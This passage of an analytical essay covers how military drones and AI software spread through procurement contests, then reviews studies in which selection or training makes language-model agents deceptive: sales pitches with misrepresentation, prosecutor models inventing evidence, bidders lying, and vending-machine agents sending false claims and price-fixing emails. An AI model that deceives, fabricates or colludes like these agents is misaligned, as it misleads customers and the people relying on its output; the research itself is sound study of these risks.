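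The results for iron, cavalry and trade routes fit the realist account fairly well. When horsemen with iron-tipped arrows threatened their neighbours, the neighbours adopted cavalry or built better armour and walls. But being close to other societies made little difference once the other factors were included, so contact through trade and conflict seems to have mattered more than distance.

The finding about size and government appears to contradict Horowitz, who expects a state's resources and organisation to decide what it adopts. Both can be right because they concern different things over different periods. A state that takes 40 years to copy a weapon may lose a war in the meantime, but it looks the same as a fast adopter in data with one observation per century. The data also track regions rather than states. If an army with cavalry conquers a kingdom without it, the region gains cavalry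 even though the kingdom never adopted it. Turchin and colleagues can't yet separate conquest from copying, so they can't say how often weapons spread in each way.

### What the record leaves out

Historians write far more about weapons that spread than about those that didn't, which makes it hard to tell whether winning battles caused the spread. Suppose history books cover only weapons that spread. If 100 new weapons win their early battles and 100 lose, and 30 of the winners spread but only 10 of the losers, then winning has tripled a weapon's chance of spreading, and three quarters of the weapons in the books are winners. If 300 weapons win instead of 100, but still only 30 of them spread, three quarters of the weapons in the books are still winners, even though winners and losers had the same 10% chance of spreading.

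Telling these cases apart requires counting the weapons that won but that nobody copied. Data on drone ownership include countries that didn't adopt drones, but drones are a weapon that did spread. Turchin and colleagues recorded technologies that societies later lost, which helps, but they chose to study key technologies rather than every weapon anyone tried.

Judgements about which weapons win also change. In 2016, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" because air defences could shoot them down. Four years later, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann wrote that Azerbaijan had used them "arguably to great effect". The TB2 drone's later troubles in Ukraine fit the 2016 prediction better. Both judgements may have been right about particular opponents, since a drone that can destroy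 one army's tanks may be useless against an army with better air defences.

It can also be unclear whether the weapon or its crew deserves the credit. Azerbaijan used its TB2 drones in combat within months of ordering them, and Drone Wars thinks Turkish contractors may have flown them. If so, a buyer who copied Azerbaijan would have got the aircraft without the experienced crews.

Governments may judge a weapon by how well it works against insurgents or terrorists rather than in wars between states. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, found that armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism in the countries that had them between 2001 and 2019. A government worried about insurgents could reasonably buy a drone that would do badly against a modern army.

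### Copying software

None of these cases involves a weapon that can be duplicated at almost no cost. In the earlier example, the weapon raised a state's chance of winning by 40 percentage points. If a state can obtain only a fraction q of that benefit, the weapon is worth buying when

40 × q > cost

If the full benefit is worth 40, a state that spends 20 must achieve more than half of it for adoption to be worthwhile. If a copy of some software costs 1, the state needs only a little more than a fortieth of the benefit, so almost any state would adopt it. But if the state must also spend 15 on collecting data, connecting the software to its equipment and training its staff, the total is 16, and it needs more than 40% of the benefit.

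Cheap copying should therefore weaken Horowitz's financial barrier more than the organisational one. A program that recognises enemy vehicles may fail if an army's cameras, terrain or opponents differ from those in its training data. Officers also have to learn when to trust its recommendations, and may get little practice before a war. The system that won the AI Cyber Challenge was free for anyone to copy, but outsiders struggled to run it. Many armies could have similar software but get very different results from it, as navies did with carriers.

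Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become so complex that countries can no longer catch up easily through reverse engineering and cyber espionage. This applies less to software, because a stolen AI model can run on any suitable computer, while a country that steals the plans for a fighter jet still has to build the factory. But a country that steals a model doesn't get later updates to it or the original army's experience of using it.

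Software is also harder to observe than hardware. A naval attaché could count the guns on a dreadnought, but a drone looks much the same from outside after an update that makes it twice as accurate. Rivals may fail to copy an improvement because they don't know about it, or buy a worse system because its owner exaggerated its performance. To avoid this, armies have to test the systems themselves.

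## Drone contests that decide military purchases

Ukraine and the United States now buy some of their drones based on how well the drones perform. Ukraine gives successful combat units points to spend on the equipment they prefer. The Pentagon has soldiers fly competing drones, then places the largest orders with the top-ranked companies. Because orders follow results within months, it is easier to see whether winning helps a design spread than it was with battleships or aircraft carriers.

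### How Ukrainian units earn their drones

Ukrainian units earn "ePoints" for combat missions and spend them on Brave1 Market, the state's online shop for military technology. The current scheme began on 1 August 2025. In its first year, more than 400 units ordered $1 billion of equipment with points and received about 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic warfare systems, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year*. It works like this:

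1. A unit carries out a mission and submits evidence. To claim a kill, it needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a reprinted Washington Post report.
2. Once officials have verified the mission, the unit receives its points.
3. The unit picks what it wants from the catalogue and orders directly from the manufacturer.
4. The state pays. Items in stock arrive in about a week.

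In its first months the scheme counted only kills and destroyed equipment. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* reports that units now also earn points for reconnaissance, delivering supplies and evacuating the wounded. This affects which machines spread, because a unit that uses ground robots to rescue wounded soldiers can now earn points to buy more robots.

The full list of point values is secret, but officials have mentioned some. A mobile rocket launcher is worth up to 50 points. Some reports give six points for a Russian soldier and others give 12, probably because in autumn 2025 officials doubled the reward for killing or gravely wounding soldiers.

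A point is worth about $115, judging by Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026), which reports that National Guard units had earned more than 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million. At that rate, 12 points buy about $1,380 of equipment. A drone used only against infantry therefore earns enough, on average, to pay for its replacement if

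chance of a verified hit × $1,380 ≥ price of the drone

Two versions of the Ukrainian Shrike drone cost $300 and $1,500 to make, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The $300 version would have to succeed about 22% of the time to pay for itself, while the $1,500 version couldn't pay for itself even if it never missed. Units probably pay more than these production costs.

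At six points per soldier, the $300 drone would have needed a success rate of about 43%, so doubling the reward made it much easier for cheap drones aimed at people to pay for themselves. Units also receive drones through the ordinary supply system, so a model that earns few points can stay in use.

### Points for killing people

The Post's report describes the scheme as part of the "gamification of war". The article begins with a video in which a Russian soldier notices an approaching drone, throws his hands above his head and runs. A second video shows his body in a field. The Ukrainian brigade that killed him submitted the videos for points.

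One ethical objection is that rewarding each death encourages crews to see people as a way of getting supplies. The laws of war also forbid attacking a soldier who has clearly surrendered, but a crew that would earn points for killing him has a reason to decide that his gesture was unclear. It is unclear from the Post's description what the soldier in the field intended.

Andrii Hrytseniuk, head of Brave1, the agency behind the scheme, summarises its philosophy as "The more you destroy, the more you receive". He attributes the higher reward for hitting Russian soldiers to changes on the battlefield. Drones had been destroying Russian vehicles so quickly that Russia pulled them back and sent small groups of infantry forward instead.

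That explains why Ukraine wanted more attacks on infantry, but it doesn't address the worry about doubtful cases. The compulsory videos record each claimed kill, so they could help, but only if somebody checks whether the attack was lawful as well as whether it earned points.

The reward seems to influence what crews do. By Ukraine's count, its drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in one month in spring 2026. The Post attributes this partly to the decision to target soldiers and partly to Russia's habit of sending large numbers of troops to attack Ukrainian positions.

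### A good drone or a good crew?

A drone that units order often can also spread through the state's own contracts. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* explains that data from the marketplace and other military systems help set the requirements for central purchasing. These data reflect the skill of a drone's crew as well as the quality of the drone, although the ministry calls them "objective".

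Suppose drones A and B are equally good. Skilled crews hit the target on 50% of flights and ordinary crews on 20%, whichever drone they use. If skilled crews make 80% of the flights with A but only 20% of those with B, the overall hit rates are:

- Drone A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%
- Drone B: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%

Suppose Drone A looks much better than its rivals because skilled crews use it. Those crews also earn more points and can order more of it, and the state may then buy it in bulk. The real scheme could easily produce this pattern, since the top units get the best hardware first, according to Euromaidan Press. To separate the drone's quality from the crew's skill, the ministry would have to compare different drones used by the same crew on the same part of the front.

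One advantage of the scheme over ordinary purchasing is that buying power should gradually move to commanders who choose well. A commander who keeps choosing bad drones will tend to earn fewer points and have less to spend next time, much as traders with inaccurate beliefs lose wealth in Blume and Easley's model. However, buying power will also move to commanders who happen to have the best pilots.

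Price can decide between similar drones. In August 2026 Brave1 Market began accepting custom orders, in which a unit specifies features such as the camera, payload and flight time. InternetUA's *Brave1 Market дозволив військовим замовляти дрони "під себе"* (2026) reports that the unit compares bids without seeing the manufacturers' names, and that if several match exactly on technical features, the cheapest wins. Hiding the names should stop a drone from selling on an outdated reputation, as the Turkish TB2 may have done. Units can pay for these orders only with their own funds, not with points.

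Mukhina (2026) reports in Euromaidan Press that by November 2026 units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment from a catalogue of 1,800 items. That total may include purchases made without points. Euromaidan Press also reports that Washington copied the marketplace to build a nearly identical one for the US military.

### The Pentagon's Gauntlets

The Pentagon plans to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones, which explode when they hit a target, by 2027 through its Drone Dominance Program. The program consists of four main competitions called Gauntlets, and the Pentagon has held two.

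DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports the results of the first Gauntlet, and Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* gives the number of flights. Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports the results of the second. The training and jamming entries below for the second Gauntlet come from plans in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*.

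| | Gauntlet 1 (early 2026) | Gauntlet 2 (late summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Drones tested | 26, from 26 companies | 23, from 19 companies |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Training for the soldiers flying them | Two hours | Four days |
| Jamming | None | Continuous |
| Range | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 long-range drones reached 15 km |
| Planned orders | About 30,000 drones | About 60,000 drones |

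The improvement in range is large, but better designs may explain only part of it. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official rules for the second Gauntlet, required drones in its separate long-range category to fly at least 10 km at a qualifying event. If the Pentagon had invited back only the 24% that reached 10 km the first time, the success rate at that distance would have risen to 100% without a change to any drone. The soldiers also had much more training. Still, 15 km is farther and the conditions were harder, so some of the improvement is probably real.

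Orders depended unusually directly on rank. Under the rules, the first-placed drone in each of the two categories would earn 8,000 orders, the second 7,000 and so on down to 4,000 for the fifth. The Californian startup Neros came first in close-quarters combat and third in long-range strikes, which should have earned it 8,000 + 6,000 = 14,000 orders. It received exactly that number, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026). Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range category, received 8,000.

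The ranking is also more reliable than those from the short trading contests between language models. The second Gauntlet had about 81 flights per drone. If one drone hits its target 60% of the time and another 50%, the better one will score more hits over 81 independent flights about 90% of the time. But if their hit rates are 52% and 50%, they will finish in the wrong order about 40% of the time. A small amount of luck can therefore decide whether a drone gets any orders, because the sixth-placed drone gets none.

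Of the 11 companies that won orders in the first Gauntlet, only Neros, Skycutter and ModalAI won again in the second under the same name. Perennial may be a fourth repeat winner, because a company connected to it probably entered its drone in the first round. Swarm Defense Technologies, XTEND and Vector won orders in the second Gauntlet after winning none in the first. Their drones may have improved, or the new tests may have suited them better.

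### What the scores reward besides hitting targets

The Pentagon ranks drones only partly on mission performance. Soldiers also rate how easy they are to set up, fly and carry, and officials assess whether the company can make them in large numbers. After the first Gauntlet, officials wrote that a drone that performs well but is difficult to operate "could score poorly". At least six companies did well in that contest's missions but received no orders because of their combined scores.

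Unlike Ukraine's custom auctions, the second Gauntlet used prices the Pentagon had fixed in advance, at $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for a close-quarters one, with explosives extra. A company can't improve its ranking by charging less, but one that can't build its drone for the fixed price has to stay out or lose money.

Finalists also had to deliver 120 drones by a deadline. A company that missed it would be out of the competition and would not be paid for its drones. This favours companies that already have working factories.

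The rules also exclude batteries and motors from China and other restricted countries, and they will get stricter in later rounds. The British company Skycutter won the first Gauntlet with a version of the Shrike drone, which its Ukrainian partner SkyFall makes at a rate of 123,000 a month. The two companies had to redesign the drone without Chinese components before they could enter it, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026).

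The original Shrike could therefore be very successful in Ukraine and still have no chance of an American order, however well it flew. How widely it spreads depends on the buyer's rules as well as its performance in combat.

### How much AI the drones carry

The Shrike that won the first Gauntlet needs little AI. A pilot steers it over a fibre-optic cable about 20 km long, so radio jamming can't block the signal. The first Gauntlet didn't test resistance to jamming, so the Shrike won without using one of its main advantages. Skycutter told Axios that many competitors had brought "quite overengineered solutions".

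Terminal guidance is the AI that has spread most visibly on attack drones. A pilot flies the drone toward a target and selects it, then software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the connection. In Ukraine this usually covers the final several hundred metres, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. A person still chooses what to attack, and KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes the AI in Ukrainian systems as "still mainly human-in-the-loop".

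Terminal guidance, which lets a drone steer itself to its target without a radio link, spread widely among Ukraine's small attack drones from 2025 and its medium-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a military news site. This fits the view that contests drive spread, because Russian jamming was defeating drones that depended on that link. But the government is also pushing for the technology. *Smart weapons*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, states the aim of putting AI and computer vision on every front-line drone.

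The ministry says that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 AI systems to strike targets, that over 200 companies make AI-enabled drones and that Brave1 Market offers 46 AI products. These figures show that military units have many AI products to choose from, but not how many they order. The first-year total of 500,000 items combines AI-guided drones with manual ones, ground robots and jamming equipment.

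Tests of the guidance software can lead to orders too. In September 2026, seven companies demonstrated systems that steer drones onto moving ground targets, and six passed and received recommendations for purchase (Шподарева, 2026, *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*). The ministry wants such tests to help it buy the most effective products as quickly as possible, according to *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (Центр журналистских расследований, 2026). But a test that six of seven companies pass mostly screens out failures, so something else, such as price or a unit's experience, has to decide which of the six systems will spread.

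The second Gauntlet produced some of the clearest examples of orders for drones with AI guidance. Neros says its winning drone, the Archer AI, can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. Perennial says its drone delivered "precise, autonomous engagement". Together the two companies won 22,000 of the roughly 60,000 planned orders, or about 37%.

It is harder to say whether they won those orders because of the AI. The rules did not require autonomy, though they included a prediction that drones with advanced features would do better than purely manual ones. The Pentagon doesn't publish its scoring method, and some of the losing drones may have had similar software. If the Archer won because it was well built and easy to fly, its guidance software is a correlated trait that spread along with the rest of the drone. Testing the same drone with its guidance switched on and off would help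 settle the question.

### A competition for the software alone

A US Air Force contest comes closer to testing the AI separately from the aircraft. The Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany human pilots into battle, and is buying the software to fly them separately. According to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, all the software must follow a government-owned standard so that any company's program can run on different aircraft.

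In June 2026 the Air Force chose six companies that could supply the software and funded three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, to compete. After six months it plans to keep one or two for a second six-month phase, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. It will then pick a main supplier by summer 2027. A company receives its full licence fee only if its software meets its users' needs, and operators' feedback and combat performance help determine the payment.

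The winning software could spread very quickly. The Air Force intends to have at least 150 of these aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. A drone maker that wins a Gauntlet has to build thousands more drones, whereas a software company can install the same program on every compatible aircraft.

So far, though, winning has had little influence on the Air Force's choices. It picked the three funded companies for their ability to meet its schedule and keep costs down. Anduril also makes one of the two aircraft, which may give it a head start in adapting software to that aircraft, although the common standard should reduce this advantage.

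The standard should also make lock-in less likely. The Air Force can buy licences from any of the six companies for six years, so a supplier that loses in 2027 could return with better software. But by then pilots will have trained with the winner's, and retraining them could take time and money, as it did with typists.

### When a supplier's terms matter more than performance

A developer can also lose military sales for reasons other than its performance in a contest. Anthropic was excluded from military contracts after a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, not over whether a competitor's models worked better.

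In this respect the dispute resembles the rule against Chinese parts. In both cases,

orders = eligibility × orders earned by performance

where eligibility is 1 if the buyer accepts the product and its terms, and 0 if it doesn't. If eligibility is 0, better performance makes no difference.

Skycutter could become eligible by changing components, whereas Anthropic would have had to give up restrictions it had imposed on purpose. Excluding Anthropic favours developers that place fewer limits on military use, even if their models perform no better in combat.

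Hendrycks expects constraints to disappear because constrained systems lose to unconstrained ones, but here a customer rejected the constraint directly. This is closer to the breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria, and it fits Boudry and Friederich's expectation that AI systems will have the traits their selectors want. The result may be much the same for a developer that hopes to keep its restrictions.

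The Pentagon's power over developers depends on whether it has other suppliers. It can easily reject a supplier's terms when several companies offer interchangeable software, as the Air Force's common standard encourages them to do. If only one company had a model that could do the job, the Pentagon would have to accept that company's limits on use or go without. A large lead in performance could then help a system with such limits spread, if the buyer valued the extra performance more than the forbidden uses. Anthropic can also keep selling to civilian customers, so losing military contracts doesn't necessarily reduce its models' overall share of use.

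## Whether selection for winning brings unwanted behaviour with it

A buyer who orders the top-scoring drone also gets its faults. A fault that is a correlated trait, meaning it is tied to whatever makes the drone win, will spread even though nobody wants it and it doesn't help the drone win.

Unwanted behaviour can also spread because it helps an agent win. A sales agent may win customers by lying, and if it does, an honest agent will lose customers to it unless the customers find out. Buyers have another option when the unwanted trait only tends to accompany a useful one. If fast agents tend to be careless, for instance, a buyer can look for a fast agent that is also careful.

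### How selection on one trait moves another

If copies are exact, only the first term of the Price equation is left, and the average of any trait changes by its covariance with fitness. Suppose fitness depends only on trait x and rises by b for each unit of it. Then for x and some other trait y,

change in x = b × Var(x)

change in y = b × Cov(x, y)

where Var(x) is the variance of x. Dividing the second line by the first gives

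change in y = change in x × Cov(x, y) ÷ Var(x)

The fraction Cov(x, y) ÷ Var(x) is the slope of the straight line that best predicts y from x. For example, suppose coding agents skip one more safety check, on average, for every five minutes they save. If customers' preference for speed cuts the average time by 30 minutes, the average agent will skip six more checks, even though no customer chose agents for skipping checks. If the slope is zero, no amount of selection for speed will change how many checks the average agent skips.

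The slope can change as the population changes. Finding out which traits are linked takes an experiment, because the equation doesn't identify them.

### A market that made its agents worse at arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues based their simulated market on a known finding that language models do arithmetic better when they write out their working. The twenty agents had to solve problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), with new numbers each round. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Agents in the accuracy market lost 500 for each wrong answer, while those in the token market lost 1 for each token they wrote and nothing for wrong answers.

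An agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80% of the time to break even, since 100 − 500 × 0.2 = 0. The average agent started at 37%, so it lost 215 units a round and could expect to go bankrupt in about five rounds. The token market was just as hard at first, because the average agent wrote 309 tokens to earn 100 units.

The researchers ran each market ten times for 25 rounds, along with a neutral version that removed and copied agents at random. These are the averages in the first and last rounds:

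| | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral version | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents' system prompts are in ordinary English, so anyone can read the instructions that spread. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

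Rewriting may by itself make agents more careful, so the markets are best compared with the neutral version. Compared with that version, the accuracy market ended with significantly higher accuracy, and the token market with significantly lower accuracy and shorter answers. The longer answers in the accuracy market could be due to rewriting alone.

Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and answer length was 0.82, so differences in length can account for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy (0.82² ≈ 0.67). The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral version, at 0.78. The link between length and accuracy therefore came from the underlying model, and the markets only determined whether the population moved towards longer, more accurate answers or shorter, less accurate ones.

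Even with such a strong correlation, the size of the side effect would have been hard to predict. In the neutral version, accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points for each extra token. In the token market, token use fell by 149 and accuracy fell by 27 points. The rate from the neutral version would have implied a fall of about 60 points, which is impossible from a starting accuracy of 37%.

The agents that came to dominate the token market were cheap to run and nearly useless to customers. Pilgrim and colleagues compare this to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks expects selection to produce, though no agent was pursuing its own interest.

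The experiment is limited in three ways. Its market paid for any answer, so it resembles a business whose customers never check the work. If customers had checked, silent calculators would have gone bankrupt too. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of problem, after a pilot in which the researchers adjusted some settings. Finally, the researchers chose a correlation between traits that they already knew about. The worrying correlated traits are the ones nobody has thought to measure, and this experiment can't show how common those are.

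### The same rule can favour generosity

An earlier experiment shows how much the underlying model matters. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game in which one agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received double the amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. After each game the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' advice and then wrote strategies.

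Over ten generations, giving increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those running on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend among those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The richest agents survived in all three cases, so selecting for individual wealth can make a population more or less generous, depending on how its members treat agents that don't give.

Small initial differences may also matter. Giving rose sharply in the three Claude runs where the first generation gave away 50% to 54% on average, but not in the two where it gave away 44% and 47%. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern is what one would expect if generosity benefits the giver only when enough others are generous.

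Selection may not explain all of the change in generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. These changes arose during copying, and Vallinder and Hughes couldn't separate their effect from that of selection because they didn't run a neutral version of the experiment, in which survival doesn't depend on performance.

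### Training a model to win customers

Most experiments on this question don't involve a population at all. They take one model and train it to win. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each task used 1,024 real products, candidates or news stories for training and another 1,024 for testing. The training worked like this:

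1. The model writes two messages about the same product.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, comment on the messages and choose one.
3. The researchers keep the message that most customers preferred and train the model to write more like it.

In a variant of the method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages for false or harmful content.

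A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, 4.9% more votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

These figures need some unpacking. "Sales" means how often simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's, so a 6.3% increase means 56.3% instead of 50%. The percentages for bad behaviour are relative increases, often from a very low base. Some of the headline pairs also combine different experiments. The 6.3% comes from the basic method and the 14.0% from the variant, while the election figures take the votes from Llama and the bad behaviour from Qwen. Matching them up properly gives a more mixed picture:

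| Task and model | Method | Win rate | Unwanted behaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Basic | 56.3% | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Variant | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Basic | 50.1% | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Elections, Qwen | Basic | 52.4% | Disinformation 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | Variant | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41% |
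| Social media, Qwen | Variant | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Variant | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.78% → 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches out of 1,024, from 23 to 27 after rounding. GPT-4o's count for the untrained model varied between 18 and 26 in three passes, so this increase could easily be noise. The social media result for Qwen is much stronger, with about 49 posts containing disinformation instead of 17. But Llama's posts on the same task became more accurate while winning more often.

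Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description hadn't mentioned the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections again rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The result therefore depends partly on the simulated audience.

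The gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. But they only read the descriptions. A buyer who paid for a silicone watch case and received a plastic one might not buy from the same seller again.

### Why this is not yet selection among systems

Keeping the preferred message and discarding the other is a form of training. It resembles selection, but it changes one model without changing how many people use that model.

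Selection among systems would begin if sellers switched from the untrained model to the trained one. The trained Llama model wins 56.2% of the time against the untrained model. If each customer compares pitches from two randomly chosen sellers, and each model's share of use matches its share of sales in the previous round, the trained model would go from 1% of use to half in roughly 40 rounds. Once it had replaced the untrained model, misrepresentation would have risen from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. Selection can't raise it further until somebody trains a more deceptive model, so most of the danger depends on what training produces.

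Harder training can produce much more unwanted behaviour. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to spot. The model had three turns to convince an AI juror, and almost all of its reward came from the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

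A stubborn juror initially put the chance of conviction at 10%. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model raised that estimate by 49 percentage points, and the trained one raised it by 86. The untrained model invented about one claim per case, while the trained one invented more than six. In an 1804 murder case involving a ghost scare in Hammersmith, for example, one false claim was that nobody had reported a phantom on the night of the killing.

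Training against jurors who were harder to convince made the model use false information more often. It did so in 73% of cases after training against a neutral juror and in nearly all cases after training against a stubborn one. The behaviour also carried over to tasks outside the training, such as persuading someone to view a house.

False information here looks like a means of winning rather than a by-product. The juror's belief tended to change more when the model misrepresented evidence, invented it or pressed the juror to change their mind, even after Wei and colleagues adjusted for the strength of the case. But some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes. The reward did not depend on whether a method was honest, so the model could learn whichever method was easiest to find during training.

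As training went on, the models got worse at recognising invented claims as false, even when the researchers asked them directly, so they may not have been lying in the ordinary sense. A model can come to mislead people more without any plan to do so, just as the agents in the token market became useless unintentionally.

### Agents that rewrite their own strategy

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is cheap enough but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but needs $6,500. Neither can honestly offer what the client wants. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o was also used to check the bidders' claims against the facts.

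After one session, the bidder reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions. Among the six models tested without explicit permission to deceive, win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of turns containing a false claim also rose for every model, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

Ying and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that deception emerges spontaneously, or that it is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no rival strategy can displace once everybody uses it. The agents had already made false claims in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised anything, so deception became denser rather than emerging. The experiment also couldn't test whether a rival strategy would displace deception, because it had no population of agents, only one agent making one revision.

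The low starting win rates are also puzzling. The client had to name a winner, but the two bidders' reported rates before revision never add up to more than 16%, so it is hard to know how much of the later improvement is real.

Agents advised not to lie could also win, and Gemini won every time. However, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session despite this advice, compared with fewer than four for agents without it. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how honest bidders would do. The scenarios are also unusually favourable to lying, because the client never learns whether the website arrived on time.

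### Whether deceivers take over a population

Testing for stability requires results for each type of agent against every other type. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) collected these results in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using games in which each agent submits a program that can read its opponent's program before choosing a move. All the agents ran on the model Kimi K2 and were given one of three instructions: maximise your score, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or use deception where it helps.

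The researchers then applied the replicator rule to the scores from two games:

- In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the opponent's colour costs the opponent points. The agents that simply maximised their score took over, and both the cooperative and the deceptive types disappeared.
- In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, and once it had, it stayed.

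The second result means that the starting mix can decide the outcome. With made-up numbers, suppose agents earn these scores:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 30 | 10 |
| Deceiver | 25 | 15 |

If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns 10 + 20x on average and a deceiver earns 15 + 10x. Cooperators earn more when x is above one half, and deceivers earn more when it is below. Two markets with the same rules could therefore fill with honest agents in one case and dishonest agents in the other, depending on the share of cooperators at the start.

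The Coin Game result isn't entirely reassuring, since agents that maximise their score also exploit opponents when they see a chance. Both results are calculated from measured scores, and no agent actually died out or was copied. The analysis contradicts the idea that deception always wins, but it can't show whether a cooperative agent would become deceptive under pressure, because instructions fixed each agent's type.

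### Misleading rivals without any training to win

AI models can deceive without being selected or specially trained to do so. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 13 advanced models running competing vending-machine businesses over a simulated year. The models were told to run the business profitably, with no mention of honesty or price-fixing. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs, and most of them contained false claims of fact.

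An agent was more likely to send a dishonest message if it was short of stock or had received one itself. Each condition was associated with about 60% higher odds, which would turn a 10% chance into about 15%. These are correlations, so they don't prove that shortages cause dishonesty.

Models that made more money in a single-player version of the business were no more likely to send misleading emails. If profit and dishonesty are unrelated, selecting the most profitable model would leave the amount of dishonesty roughly unchanged. But 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the single-player ranking might not match the ranking in direct competition.

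### Petrol prices in Germany

In one of the emails, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that rival machines charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. German petrol stations seem to have reached higher prices without sending such messages.

Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available to the stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what it did to margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. No public list shows which stations bought the software, so they had to infer it from the stations' prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain how in a summary of the study. They looked for sudden changes in four things:

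- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to a rival's change
- how it responded to crude oil prices
- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software reached the market.

A well-managed station might adopt the software early and also earn more for other reasons. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office can encourage its stations to buy the software, but its decision to do so shouldn't depend on how good any one station's manager is.

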